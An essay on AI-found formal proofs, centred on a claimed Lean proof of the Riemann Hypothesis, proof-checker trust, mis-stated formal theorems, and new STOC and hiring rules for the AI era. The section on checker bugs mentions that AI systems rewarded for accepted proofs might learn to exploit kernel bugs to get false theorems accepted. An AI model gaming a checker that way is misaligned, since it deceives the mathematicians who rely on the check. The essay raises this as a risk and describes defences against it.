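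On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the code at 1,000 lines an hour, for 2,000 hours a year, would take eight and a half years.

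People could nevertheless confirm within a day that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four grounds:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
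4. Several proof checkers, some of them by outside developers working in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumptions.

Mathematicians who accept this proof are relying on the checkers, not on Claude's opinion of its own work. This is the main difference from asking a chatbot whether its last answer was right. They also have evidence that their acceptance doesn't come from automation bias, because many people looked for a flaw with tools that would have found one.

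Reading the proof line by line would probably be a weaker test. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, an expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

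### When the checker is wrong

The kernel is also software and can have bugs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, describes how Ramana Kumar exploited a kernel bug to make Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one had missed.

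AI agents are very good at finding bugs that let a proof checker accept a false theorem, as Lean's creator de Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. This is a serious concern for AI-written proofs, because a system rewarded for every accepted proof might learn to exploit such bugs. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Another, con-ron, repeats the work in a different programming language, in case the software that runs con-leche has a bug.

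Claude wrote con-leche under an expert's supervision, so Claude's software helped to check Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had to trust Claude, though, because Lean's official kernel had checked the proof about con-leche, and checkers written by other developers also accepted the Riemann proof.

### What people still have to read

No checker can verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". This looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

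Lean would accept it as a statement, but nobody could prove it, so the mistake would be noticed. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no n would qualify. The statement would then be true and simple to prove, but proving it would not prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because people had already written its formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before Alpöge's proof, using only definitions from Mathlib. Anyone who doubts the result can read a short statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines of proof.

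Other results leave people more to read. The company Axiom Math used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard says in the Xena post that he has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

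Readers can also trust the label "checked in Lean" too much. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees code may assume that it covers the main result, much as the mere presence of links reassured people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

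Even when the code proves the right theorem, its proof may differ from the one in the paper. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing this for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A researcher who borrows a step from the written proof therefore can't assume that a computer has checked it.

### Does anyone need to understand the proof?

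Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are and puts Alpöge's last. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he intends to do his best to understand and explain the argument. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with AI help, but the guide still rests on thirteen assumptions it does not prove. A shorter version of the Lean proof, posted five days after the original, has 76,000 lines and may be an easier place to start.

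One can argue that none of this matters once the proof is correct. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) writes about proofs that software works as intended. He holds that if the statement being proved is right, in theory only the existence of a proof matters, with two exceptions: people may have to adapt a proof when the software changes, and a very complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory. On this view, human effort is a bottleneck worth removing. The seL4 team spent about ten times as long proving their operating-system kernel correct as they did designing and writing it. Requiring a person to follow every step of an AI-written proof would give up much of the time saved and add little safety.

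The argument also applies to a good deal of mathematics. Many published theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and people who use them only need to know that the hypothesis is true.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, objects that academic mathematics is about understanding and that usefulness can't be separated from it, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. For example, five days before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) explained in a post that an answer would do little for weather forecasting, which already works well. The hope was that solving the problem would prepare the field for further progress, and Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil the problem for that purpose.

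Each side is right about a different kind of user. A correct proof is enough for an engineer who wants a program not to crash, but a number theorist who wants to extend Alpöge's method needs to know why it works. The two sides mainly disagree about whether people will still work to understand proofs when checking them no longer requires it.

One encouraging case involves the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in OpenAI's October release. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs. He quoted his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson reports that within a month she had studied the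 proof with colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and given two whiteboard talks on it.

But this took several leading experts, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, and most are unlikely to get as much attention. If students also stop working through proofs, fewer people may have the skill to understand the next release.

### The STOC 2027 rules

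The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, its committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee fears that it will receive too many papers to discuss properly, that more of them will be mediocre, and that speakers won't be able to answer basic questions about their own work. It therefore adopted these rules for 2027 as an experiment:

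- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Reviewers can see the authors' names, because authors should be willing to stand behind their work.
- The organisers post every submission publicly. This is meant to discourage unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers use AI without breaking confidentiality.
- Every submission needs a video in which at least one author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, and the committee expects them to disclose how.

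The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without the new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. A limit of five papers per author restrains only the most prolific. If everyone who used to submit one paper now submits two, the total doubles and nobody reaches the limit. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow also points out that the limit might hurt students whose supervisor writes many papers.

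Alpöge's proof would probably have failed to meet these rules in November, since there was no paper and he did not yet fully understand the proof. This is a good reason not to make understanding a condition for releasing a result. It is a weaker objection to the rules themselves, because a conference needs speakers who can answer questions, and mathematicians could get the proof from Alpöge's website.

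### Can AI prepare the video?

AI can do most of the preparation for a STOC author video. In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for a video of 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to help with the slides, structure and editing, but an author must be visible and give the talk. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys tools that turn papers into slides and videos. An author could also ask a model for a script and read it out.

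Fortnow is fairly relaxed about this in his post on Computational Complexity. He expects reviewers to notice a script, and considers a fully generated video of an author too expensive for now. His confidence about scripts seems optimistic, because a practised speaker can make one sound natural. Reviewers also don't have to watch the videos. Watching all 1,665 once would take at least 555 hours, or more than five and a half hours for each of the 99 committee members.

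The video may still do some good. Authors who rehearse a 20-minute explanation will probably learn something about their paper, and the extra work makes mass submission less attractive. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, which gives authors a reason to take the talk seriously. But this could also penalise people who are nervous on camera or, as Fortnow worries, people whose first language isn't English.

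One of the committee's main concerns was whether an author can answer a question, which a ten-minute live call could show and a recording cannot. Calls for 300 papers under serious consideration would take 50 hours in total. Authors could still prepare with AI, as Moshkovitz did, but they would have to answer from their own understanding.

### Three papers and a chalk talk

A group of theory faculty, quoted in *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), has proposed something similar for hiring. They recommend that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, which the candidate chooses, along with any number of earlier ones. They also recommend that committees test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands these works, for instance in a "chalk talk", where the candidate explains them at a board.

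The limit removes much of the incentive to produce papers in bulk, since a candidate with twelve recent papers gets no credit for nine of them. A chalk talk also allows follow-up questions. AI disclosures and recommendation letters look like weak alternatives. Fortnow expects candidates to word their disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees use them to judge candidates, and he says that many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated too.

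A candidate could still do well by explaining an idea that came entirely from an AI model. This may be acceptable, because a department needs someone who understands the material well enough to teach it and choose what to study next. But departments interview only a few candidates, so the proposal does less to improve the first round, when committees decide whom to invite.

Nobody has yet tested whether any of these measures work. STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, according to its call for papers.

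### Fields without a checker

Most research has no proof checker like Lean. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of verifying an AI system's claims. Formal proof checkers are at the top, followed by software tests and physical experiments, with human judgement and a model's own assessment near the bottom. Of the 24 automated research systems the paper examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had any reported method for checking whether their ideas or results were new.

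Literature summaries mostly depend on the weaker methods. To check in Lean that naps help young children remember new words, our nap researcher would have to define "nap", "help" and "young". Even then, no proof could settle the question, because the answer depends on what happened to real children. Software can recalculate an average or confirm that a quoted passage appears in the cited paper, but it can't detect that the control group also napped if the paper doesn't mention it.

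Research ideas are no easier to check in mathematics. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving. A mathematician who asks an assistant what to work on next therefore has to judge the suggestion much as the nap researcher does, by looking for earlier work, trying a small case and asking colleagues who know the field.
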